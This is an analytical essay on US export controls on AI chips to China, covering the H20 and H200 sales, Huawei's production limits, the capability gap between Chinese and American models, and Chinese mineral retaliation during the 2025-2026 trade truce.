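Jensen Huang argued for years, as Nvidia's chief executive, that the United States should sell AI chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang's view that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese companies will buy American chips if the United States lets them.
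2. Those purchases replace purchases from Chinese chipmakers.
3. Chinese chipmakers then have less money for research, and hear less from customers about what their chips do badly.
4. China stays dependent on American suppliers, which is worth more to the United States than the computing power it gives up.

People who want to withhold the chips argue instead that:

1. Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and will find customers for it.
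2. Chinese chipmakers can already sell every AI chip they make.
3. American chips therefore add to China's supply and replace very little of it.
4. The extra computing power helps Chinese AI more than the sales help the United States.

In Senate committee testimony titled *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) points out that China came to lead in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls to push it. This is good evidence that selling chips to China does not prevent self-reliance. It doesn't show that withholding them has no effect, because a company with a captive market may still learn faster than one without.

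Software is the best reason to expect such an effect. Developers write AI programs for one chipmaker's software, such as Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN, and switching is laborious. Geopolitechs warns that Nvidia could be shut out of China even after Washington relaxes the controls, because customers will have settled on Chinese suppliers and their software.

The two sides disagree most usefully about replacement. If American companies sell computing power S to China, and a fraction d of it replaces Chinese chips, then China gains

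S × (1 − d).

Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 H200s. If Huawei has a waiting list, it sells as many chips as before, so d is 0 and China gains all 100,000. If Huawei has unsold chips and Nvidia's customers would all have bought those instead, d is 1, so China gains no computing power and Huawei loses the sales. The case for selling is therefore stronger when Chinese chipmakers have chips they can't sell than when they can't make enough to meet demand.

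### What happened to the H20 and the H200

The United States has tried both denial and dependence since April 2025, when it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the government decided to allow the sales again, and it then arranged to take 15 per cent of the proceeds.

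By then Beijing had become the obstacle to sales. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July over alleged back doors in the H20. State media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. By October regulators had banned all H20 purchases.

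Washington next considered selling the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress calculated that a Chinese developer could use B30As to match an American training cluster for about 20 per cent more. If the United States sold no AI chips to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, American companies would get 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese ones. With B30A sales, they would get less than four times as much.

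In December 2025, President Trump instead approved sales of the older H200 in return for a 25 per cent share. McGuire objected in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it was still the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. The January 2026 rule set the conditions, including American testing and a cap on sales at half of domestic purchases. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

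The 25 per cent payment conflicts with the aim of keeping China dependent. If Nvidia passes the cost on, American chips become more expensive and Huawei gains some protection from competition. Routing the chips through the United States also made the Chinese government worry about hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

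Chinese companies wanted the chips anyway. By 11 May, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell them more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. But buyers held back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

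The first substantial deliveries came in about August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved each purchase separately and wanted most of the remaining chips to stay in Hong Kong. This was close to a refusal, because Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of 581 megawatts and the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was reportedly holding would need about 625 even before cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

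Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong. The quarter's sales can't have included many of them, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become acting chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

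This weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. Beijing decided how many American chips Chinese companies could use and chose a number too small to hurt Huawei. Huang had already told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

The Chinese restrictions are weaker evidence that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever the consequences. Feith suggests that some officials may have been holding out for Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, and that some companies already had better chips through smuggling or rental. IFP expected the restrictions to be short-lived because Huawei could not meet demand. They lasted longer than it expected, but Beijing relaxed them a little.

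A leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, may explain why. According to the transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a new model and had received 16,000. DeepSeek had also repeatedly tried and failed to train an earlier model on Huawei chips. Chinese developers now increasingly use domestic chips to run their models and keep Nvidia's for training. If Beijing admits only enough H200s for training, China gains computing power where Huawei is weakest, and Huawei loses little of its market.

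### How many chips Huawei makes

IFP compared analysts' forecasts of Huawei's output, based mostly on the capacity of its suppliers. It converted them to B300-equivalents, the number of B300s with the same computing power. The forecasts for 2026 ranged from 62,000 to 160,000, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million from American companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave the low figure, expected production problems to cut Huawei's output by more than half from 2025, while Bloomberg expected it to grow by about two-thirds.

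Epoch AI made a newer estimate by working out how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support. Every AI chip needs memory, and Huawei has had to design its Ascend chips around whatever memory it can get.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
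| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

These 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent.

It reaches only 6 per cent even at the favourable ends of the ranges. The comparison leaves out Google, Amazon and other American chip designers, as well as Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals.

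A B300 is nearly four times as fast as an H100, so IFP's range comes to roughly 240,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's figure. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which went into mass production only in 2026, after IFP had published. Without it, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 500,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

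The H200 and the H100 have the same total processing performance (TPP). If all 879,868 approved chips had reached Chinese companies, they would have added at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire production for the year. Very little of this would have replaced Huawei chips, because even the planned 750,000 950PRs would probably fall short of demand (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This suggests that d was probably close to 0, at least in 2026.

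The protected market has clearly made Huawei richer. The company expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). That money pays for research that could matter in the 2030s, but it does less to raise output now because Huawei's suppliers cannot freely buy the machines they need.

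### Memory first, lithography later

High-bandwidth memory is scarce in China because Chinese manufacturers started making it late. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one or two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT.

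CXMT is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers it starts each month for this memory to rise from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. That would help Huawei less than it seems to, because Nvidia's chips will also improve. Epoch AI divides the gap between the companies into the amount of usable memory each has and the computing power its chips provide for each gigabyte. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce

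73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times as much computing power in 2026, and

11 × 9 ≈ 100 times as much in 2028.

Huawei's output would therefore rise from about half a per cent of Nvidia's to about 1 per cent. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provided, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

The gap is smaller for running models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. A buyer might also get similar value from either company. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which can read 8,000. Both provide 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar, although Nvidia's better software would probably give it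 an advantage.

As memory becomes less scarce, the speed of each chip matters more, and that speed depends partly on lithography. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, the Chinese foundry SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. A Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machine could remove much of that disadvantage, but Epoch AI does not expect one until after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead, though the first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

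American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic about Chinese chipmaking equipment. It describes an "era of Chinese ascendancy" and expects dramatic effects on the global industry by the end of the decade. SMIC also aims to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold in two years. But more wafers don't produce more finished AI chips while memory is short, and defects also limit output. IFP cites estimates that only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's AI chips come out of the factory working, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's.

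Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. At that level, Huawei could probably supply much of the Chinese market, and American sales would start to replace Chinese chips. The case for selling would then be much stronger.

Its supporters can fairly object that 2030 would be too late to win back customers who had spent years adapting their software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI accepts that this could happen, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei chips discover faults that Huawei can then fix. But it finds that this process is still at an early stage, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. The controls therefore do real harm by helping Huawei improve its software, but so far much less than adding hundreds of thousands of H200s to China's supply would do.

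Both sides of the debate over selling AI chips to China have reason to restrict chipmaking machines. IFP considers tighter limits on the machines the best way to preserve the American advantage in the long term. James Lewis, who would rather sell China the chips, also wants to withhold the machines.

### What the controls do to companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures what happens to American suppliers when the US government restricts their Chinese customers. It matches every Chinese addition to the Entity List and two similar lists with records of who supplies whom, and identifies suppliers for 92 restricted Chinese companies.

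They then compared American companies that had been selling to a restricted customer with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists. The researchers followed both groups from three years before each listing to three years after. The two groups had followed similar paths before the listing, so if the affected companies lost more customers than the others afterward, the listing was probably the cause.

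The affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships than similar exporters did, even with Chinese customers who were not on any list. They also started at least 60 per cent fewer relationships with new Chinese customers. They may have feared that other Chinese companies would pass the goods on or be listed next. Selective controls can therefore reduce trade well beyond the companies they name.

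The suppliers did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell relative to the comparison group, though their capital investment did not fall significantly. Their share prices dropped by about 2.5 per cent around the announcements, after adjusting for the wider market. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. These figures reflect the losses investors expected, and actual losses may be larger or smaller.

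*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by three of the same researchers (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli), found that the losses spread to ordinary savers. Mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns, and their managers sold shares in companies that export to China.

In early 2026 Nvidia, by contrast, reported quarterly revenue 73 per cent higher than a year earlier, with almost no data-centre sales to China. Customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could make. Most of the suppliers in the study sold other electronics and machinery, and the share-price data ended in 2022, before the AI boom. The average loss is therefore a better guide to the cost of broader controls than to the cost of restricting AI chips now. If demand for AI chips fell, the loss of Chinese customers would reduce Nvidia's sales much more.

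Restricted Chinese companies found new suppliers at home and bought more from foreign companies that the American rules did not cover. That supports the claim that denial creates customers for Chinese industry. However, a count of suppliers doesn't show whether the replacements were as good, and Chinese chipmakers can't replace high-bandwidth memory just by switching suppliers.

Research on innovation has a similar difficulty. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, cites work by Han, Jiang and Mei that found China also responded by subsidising domestic innovation. Subsidies can raise research spending and patent counts even if the controls themselves have no effect. A patent may also describe a chip that no Chinese factory can make in quantity. To show that the controls had backfired, a study would have to find that Chinese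 companies made more or better chips than they would have without the controls.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Supporters and critics of the controls both point to the gap between American and Chinese AI models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures this gap by rating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The further a model's ability exceeds a task's difficulty, the more likely it is to succeed. CAISI then looks for the date when an American model first reached a Chinese model's ability rating.

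CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in this way on nine sets of tasks, in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity. It scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds were about

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5 times as good.

On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

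Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that open-weight models were catching up in cybersecurity.

| Evaluator | Chinese model | Skills tested | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All | 6 months |
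| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to nearly close the gap, coming third in a general ranking by the research company Artificial Analysis in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth by September. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at cyberattacks than its ranking implied. In tests reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to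 exploit 41 flaws in a web browser's software. The best American models gained full control, the most serious result, in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

Evaluators also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI in May described the gap as widening, while Artificial Analysis described it as roughly constant.

### What a gap in months can show

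We can't tell from a six-month gap alone how well the controls work. They may work very well, since Chinese models might have been level with American ones or ahead without them. They may also do nothing, because American developers have more money and might have been six months ahead even if Chinese developers could have bought any chip they wanted.

Chinese developers can also keep up in ways that have little to do with chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is right, a narrow gap between Chinese and American models is better evidence of distillation than of how well chip controls work.

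A gap measured in months is also ambiguous. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a Chinese model released in June matches an American one from the previous December, a gap of six months by the first measure. If a shortage of chips then slows the Chinese developer, it may need a year to match the best American model of June. Evaluators usually report the first measure, but the effect of a shortage would appear sooner in the second.

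Computing power is a more direct measure, because it is what the controls restrict. According to Epoch AI, about 10 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that a shortage of chips and memory holds Chinese AI back, and that cheap electricity and plentiful engineers can't make up for it. These figures don't show how much of the shortage the controls caused, or how much the shortage has slowed the development of Chinese models.

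A better test would compare Chinese developers whose supply of chips suddenly changes with similar ones whose supply does not. The effect of the change would be

(improvement of the developers that lose chips) − (improvement of the others).

Researchers could study this using the remote-access rule, which will apply to existing foreign data centres from February 2027. They could compare developers that had relied on those data centres with developers that already used chips in China, measuring the size and performance of their next models. The H200 deliveries of 2026 are less suitable, because Beijing chose who received them and may have favoured the developers it expected to do best.

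Even that comparison would probably understate the effect. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so a developer that loses its chips can build on the work of another that has kept them. And if the developers that lose their rented chips buy Huawei's instead, the others will wait longer for their own Huawei chips.

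## Retaliation and the use of controls in bargaining

The United States also depends on China for metals, magnets and components that its factories use, so Beijing can answer an export control with one of its own. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had little to withhold apart from the gas behind the 1982 pipeline dispute.

The exports that give China the most leverage are cheap compared with the products that depend on them. Suppose, for illustration, that a $40,000 car needs $100 worth of Chinese magnets that no other country can supply. By withholding the magnets, China gives up $100 of sales and stops $40,000 of production. An American ban on AI chips costs the seller more relative to what it blocks, because chips account for much of the price of a data centre.

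### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Gallium and germanium are minor metals that refiners mostly recover as by-products, gallium from aluminium ore and germanium from zinc ore and coal ash. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. The rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strongest permanent magnets. A little dysprosium or terbium helps a magnet keep its strength when it gets hot, as in a car motor or a missile.

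The table's US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 come from The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The other figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026), which takes most of them from the bank ING and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Material and stage | China's share of world output |
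|---|---|
| Gallium, primary low-purity metal | 99 per cent |
| Germanium metal | Largest producer, share not given |
| Antimony, mining | 36 per cent |
| Natural graphite | About 80 per cent |
| Tungsten, mining | About 80 per cent |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | About 60 per cent |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | 91 per cent |
| Permanent magnets | 94 per cent |

China's share of the rare earth supply chain grows at each later stage, so a new mine in Australia or California helps little if its owner has to send the ore to China for refining. Other countries could refine rare earths without a scientific breakthrough, which China needs to replace ASML's best machines, but they would still need years to build the plants and train people to run them.

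### Licences on the American pattern

China's rules for these materials look much like American ones. An exporter of a dual-use item applies to the commerce ministry for a licence. The ministry also keeps its own version of the Entity List. In April 2025 it banned dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

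In October 2025 China's commerce ministry claimed authority over goods made outside China, creating a counterpart to the US foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or if it had made them with Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry also planned to refuse most licences for companies at least half owned by those on its lists, similar to a rule BIS had announced ten days earlier.

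Licensing gives Beijing finer control than a ban does. Officials can slow exports by taking longer to process applications, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are being careful or applying pressure.

### From the minerals ban to the truce

On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China's next measure, in April 2025, did more damage. After President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and car plants in the United States and Europe had to shut down temporarily, according to Canadian Mining Journal.

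Washington started making concessions that summer, dropping its restrictions on chip-design software and allowing H20 sales again.

Then, at the end of September, BIS issued its affiliates rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year Following U.S.-China* (2025), the rule covered any foreign company in which listed entities owned at least 50 per cent in total, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a firm and another owned 20 per cent, exporters had to treat the firm as if it were listed too.

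China responded on 9 October with the wider rare-earth controls and new controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. China would suspend the October controls, drop its retaliatory tariffs and buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.

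The two governments described the deal differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and called this the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. Beijing confirmed only that it would suspend the October rules. *The Trump–Xi meeting. A fragile truce on unclear conditions* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, warned that this disagreement could restart the dispute.

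Trade data from the following months fit the Chinese version better. In May 2026 Chinese exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium to the United States were still about half what they had been in the year before the controls, according to Canadian Mining Journal. The truce had stopped China from tightening the controls further, but the April 2025 licensing system remained in place.

America's allies had reason to be uneasy about the terms. OSW points out that general licences for American companies and their suppliers would put European companies outside those supply chains at a disadvantage. The deal also settled a dispute to which the United States was not a party. The Dutch government had taken control of the Dutch part of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars, and China had stopped exports from the company's Chinese plants. The White House listed the resumption of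 those exports among its achievements. Allies may cooperate more on export controls if Washington can get them minerals and chips, but they may also prefer to make their own arrangements with Beijing.

### Extensions, Shenzhen and the November rule

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and announced an extension to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports Bessent's view that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. In early November, China issued a notice extending its suspension of the October 2025 controls, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and BIS issued one extending its suspension of the affiliates rule.

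A week later BIS issued its rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. The Chinese commerce ministry replied that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

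Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after that statement. The first official accounts mentioned no settlement on chips. They also gave no starting date for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of each side's goods that the two countries' new Board of Trade had been negotiating (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November. Instead it extended the suspension to 27 January. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

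Several things could explain this restraint. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and Chinese officials seem to regard the rule as the work of Trump's subordinates. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. According to The Straits Times, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch". China also doesn't yet know how much the rule will hurt. Existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences, and both suspensions will have expired by then unless China renews them. Short extensions let China postpone a decision.

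After a short calm, China announced on 30 November that exports of humanoid robots, their components and software would require licences from 29 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) relays a Reuters report that restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products will follow. The US government had just announced 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, which it considers consistent with the truce, and on the same day it warned American companies about doing business in China.

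That warning concerned several recent Chinese decrees. Martin reports in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that one of them lets officials seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls. China could now press foreign companies with assets there to ignore American law, as European governments did with their own companies in the pipeline dispute. Samsung and SK hynix would be in a particularly awkward position because they have large memory plants in China.

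### Can a security control also be a bargaining counter?

An export control imposed for security may have the same wording as one imposed for bargaining, but the reasons for lifting them differ. A government should lift a security control when the item no longer matters much or the rival can get it elsewhere, whereas it should lift one imposed for bargaining when the rival offers enough in return, even if the item is as dangerous as ever.

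By this test, the affiliates rule became a bargaining tool within about a month. Subsidiaries of listed companies could pass goods to their parents as easily in November 2025 as in September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the law on threats to national security and foreign policy but doesn't explain why the rule can stay suspended until January 2027 despite those threats. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the rule has been suspended, not repealed, and that the bureau can bring it back without further notice.

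One rule can serve both purposes, though. The United States got a partly military benefit in return, since rare earths go into weapons. A 2018 law restricts the Pentagon's purchases of sensitive Chinese materials, and in July 2026 Trump ordered it to stop granting most exemptions from 1 January. But according to Freedom Bunker, which cites Bloomberg, suppliers warned that they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines without Chinese material, and Pentagon officials have privately told contractors that exemptions will still be available in urgent cases. A government that tolerates some diversion of chips to keep making missiles is choosing between two security risks.

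A rule is also more useful in bargaining if it has real security value, because the other side will believe that the government might keep it. But once China knows that a rule can be bargained away, it has reason to make new threats. OSW thinks the Busan deal strengthened Beijing's belief that such tactics work. Bargaining rules away also makes Washington's requests to its allies harder to defend. A Dutch minister asked to give up machine sales for security might wonder why Washington suspended one of its own security rules in a deal that included soybeans.

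### Commerce and Treasury

The clearest evidence that bargaining has affected the controls is the rules and listings that were never issued. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the listings. According to people familiar with the matter, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, feared the listings would increase tensions with China. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) quotes Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, saying that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". CXMT may have been the most important omission, because Huawei is counting on CXMT's memory chips.

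The disagreement became public in November, after the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites sources who said Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this at the White House. The Commerce Department denied it.

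Trump then more or less confirmed the reason for the delay. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China" (Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*). This is unusually direct evidence that the government held back a security measure to protect the truce. Other reasons may have contributed. Lutnick reportedly also believed that keeping China dependent on American technology served US interests, and members of Congress suspect that Nvidia had too much influence.

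When BIS issued the data-centre rule, it said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Agencies don't normally distance themselves from their own rules in this way, and WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of the split.

Bessent, who negotiated the truce, pushed for the tougher policy, and the Commerce Department resisted it even though it runs export controls. Bessent may have judged that China would tolerate more than Lutnick feared. So far that looks right, since China extended its minerals suspension the day after Commerce finally listed Megaspeed.

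### When a control survives

A small model can show what such a judgement involves. Suppose that denying China some technology is worth V a year to the United States, and that Chinese retaliation would cost it L. The probability of retaliation is p if the United States keeps the control and q if it lifts it. The United States should keep the control if

V > (p − q) × L.

The probability q matters because China might withhold minerals in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs even if the United States had lifted the control. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

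| Situation | V | L | p | q | Expected loss from keeping the control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak threat | 30 | 100 | 30% | 10% | 20 | Survives |
| Strong threat | 30 | 100 | 60% | 10% | 50 | Traded away |
| Strong threat, but China often breaks its promises | 30 | 100 | 60% | 40% | 20 | Survives |
| Strong threat, new mines and refineries outside China | 30 | 50 | 60% | 10% | 25 | Survives |
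| The same, with new chip plants in China | 15 | 50 | 60% | 10% | 25 | Traded away |

New mines and refineries help a control last because they make retaliation less damaging. New Chinese chip plants have the opposite effect, because the control then denies China less. Whether a control lasts therefore depends heavily on which side builds faster.

On current forecasts, the United States will reduce its dependence slowly. The IEA estimates that the magnet plants announced outside China would meet well below 20 per cent of demand there even in 2035, although Trump said in November that the United States would match China's rare-earth production within ten months. If those plants reduced L from 100 to 80, the strong threat in the table would still cost 40, and the United States would still give up the control. In Epoch AI's very optimistic case, Huawei supplies much of the Chinese market by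 2030.

This comparison is probably too pessimistic about the United States, because even a small supply can prevent a disproportionate share of the losses. A country with only a few magnets of its own can put them in missiles and let car makers wait. Stockpiles help in the same way. If its own chips improved, China would also have less reason to threaten or risk a trade war over American ones.

The United States can also give up one control to keep another. Suppose the affiliates rule is worth 10, the chip limits are worth 30, and retaliation would cause a loss of 100. If suspending the affiliates rule reduces the probability of retaliation from 60 to 10 per cent, the United States gives up 10 to reduce its expected loss by 50, and it keeps the chip limits. The Busan deal looks rather like this. But a government that expects to bargain this way has a reason to write rules it can later give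 up, and so does its rival. China agreed to suspend its October 2025 controls less than a month after announcing them, and won a concession in return.

### Restraint or a ceiling

The truce may make export controls easier to sustain. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes the Busan deal as a promise by each side not to take steps the other would consider a major escalation. If so, the United States can keep most of its existing controls. The White House's list of American concessions did not include the chip limits of 2022 and 2023 or the controls on memory and chipmaking tools. China kept its April 2025 licensing, and neither side had to admit defeat.

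Triolo also argues, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), that escalating to force a settlement has become "a dead end", because each control invites another and companies on both sides suffer. But he wrote this after a May summit at which the leaders apparently failed to renew the promise. The restraint he describes is therefore more a habit than an agreement, and each government interprets it to suit itself.

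China may now have a say in how strict American controls can be. The absence of Entity List additions and the suspension of the affiliates rule support this interpretation. The later approval of H200 sales might too, although the administration also had commercial reasons for it.

A freeze also harms some controls more than others. A limit on chip speed can work for years without changes, at least until the rival's own chips catch up, but a list of company names needs frequent updates because smugglers can set up a new company in days. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which the player has to keep hitting. If the truce stops the United States from adding names, it weakens enforcement of the chip limits even though their text stays the same.

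The November rule suggests that the United States can tighten controls further without provoking retaliation than Lutnick and Kessler had assumed. The rule was a large new restriction, and China did not bring back its minerals ban. But it is too early to say that the United States has avoided retaliation, because BIS has hardly begun to enforce the rule. Trump and Xi will meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and BIS can approve any number of data-centre licences without amending the regulation.
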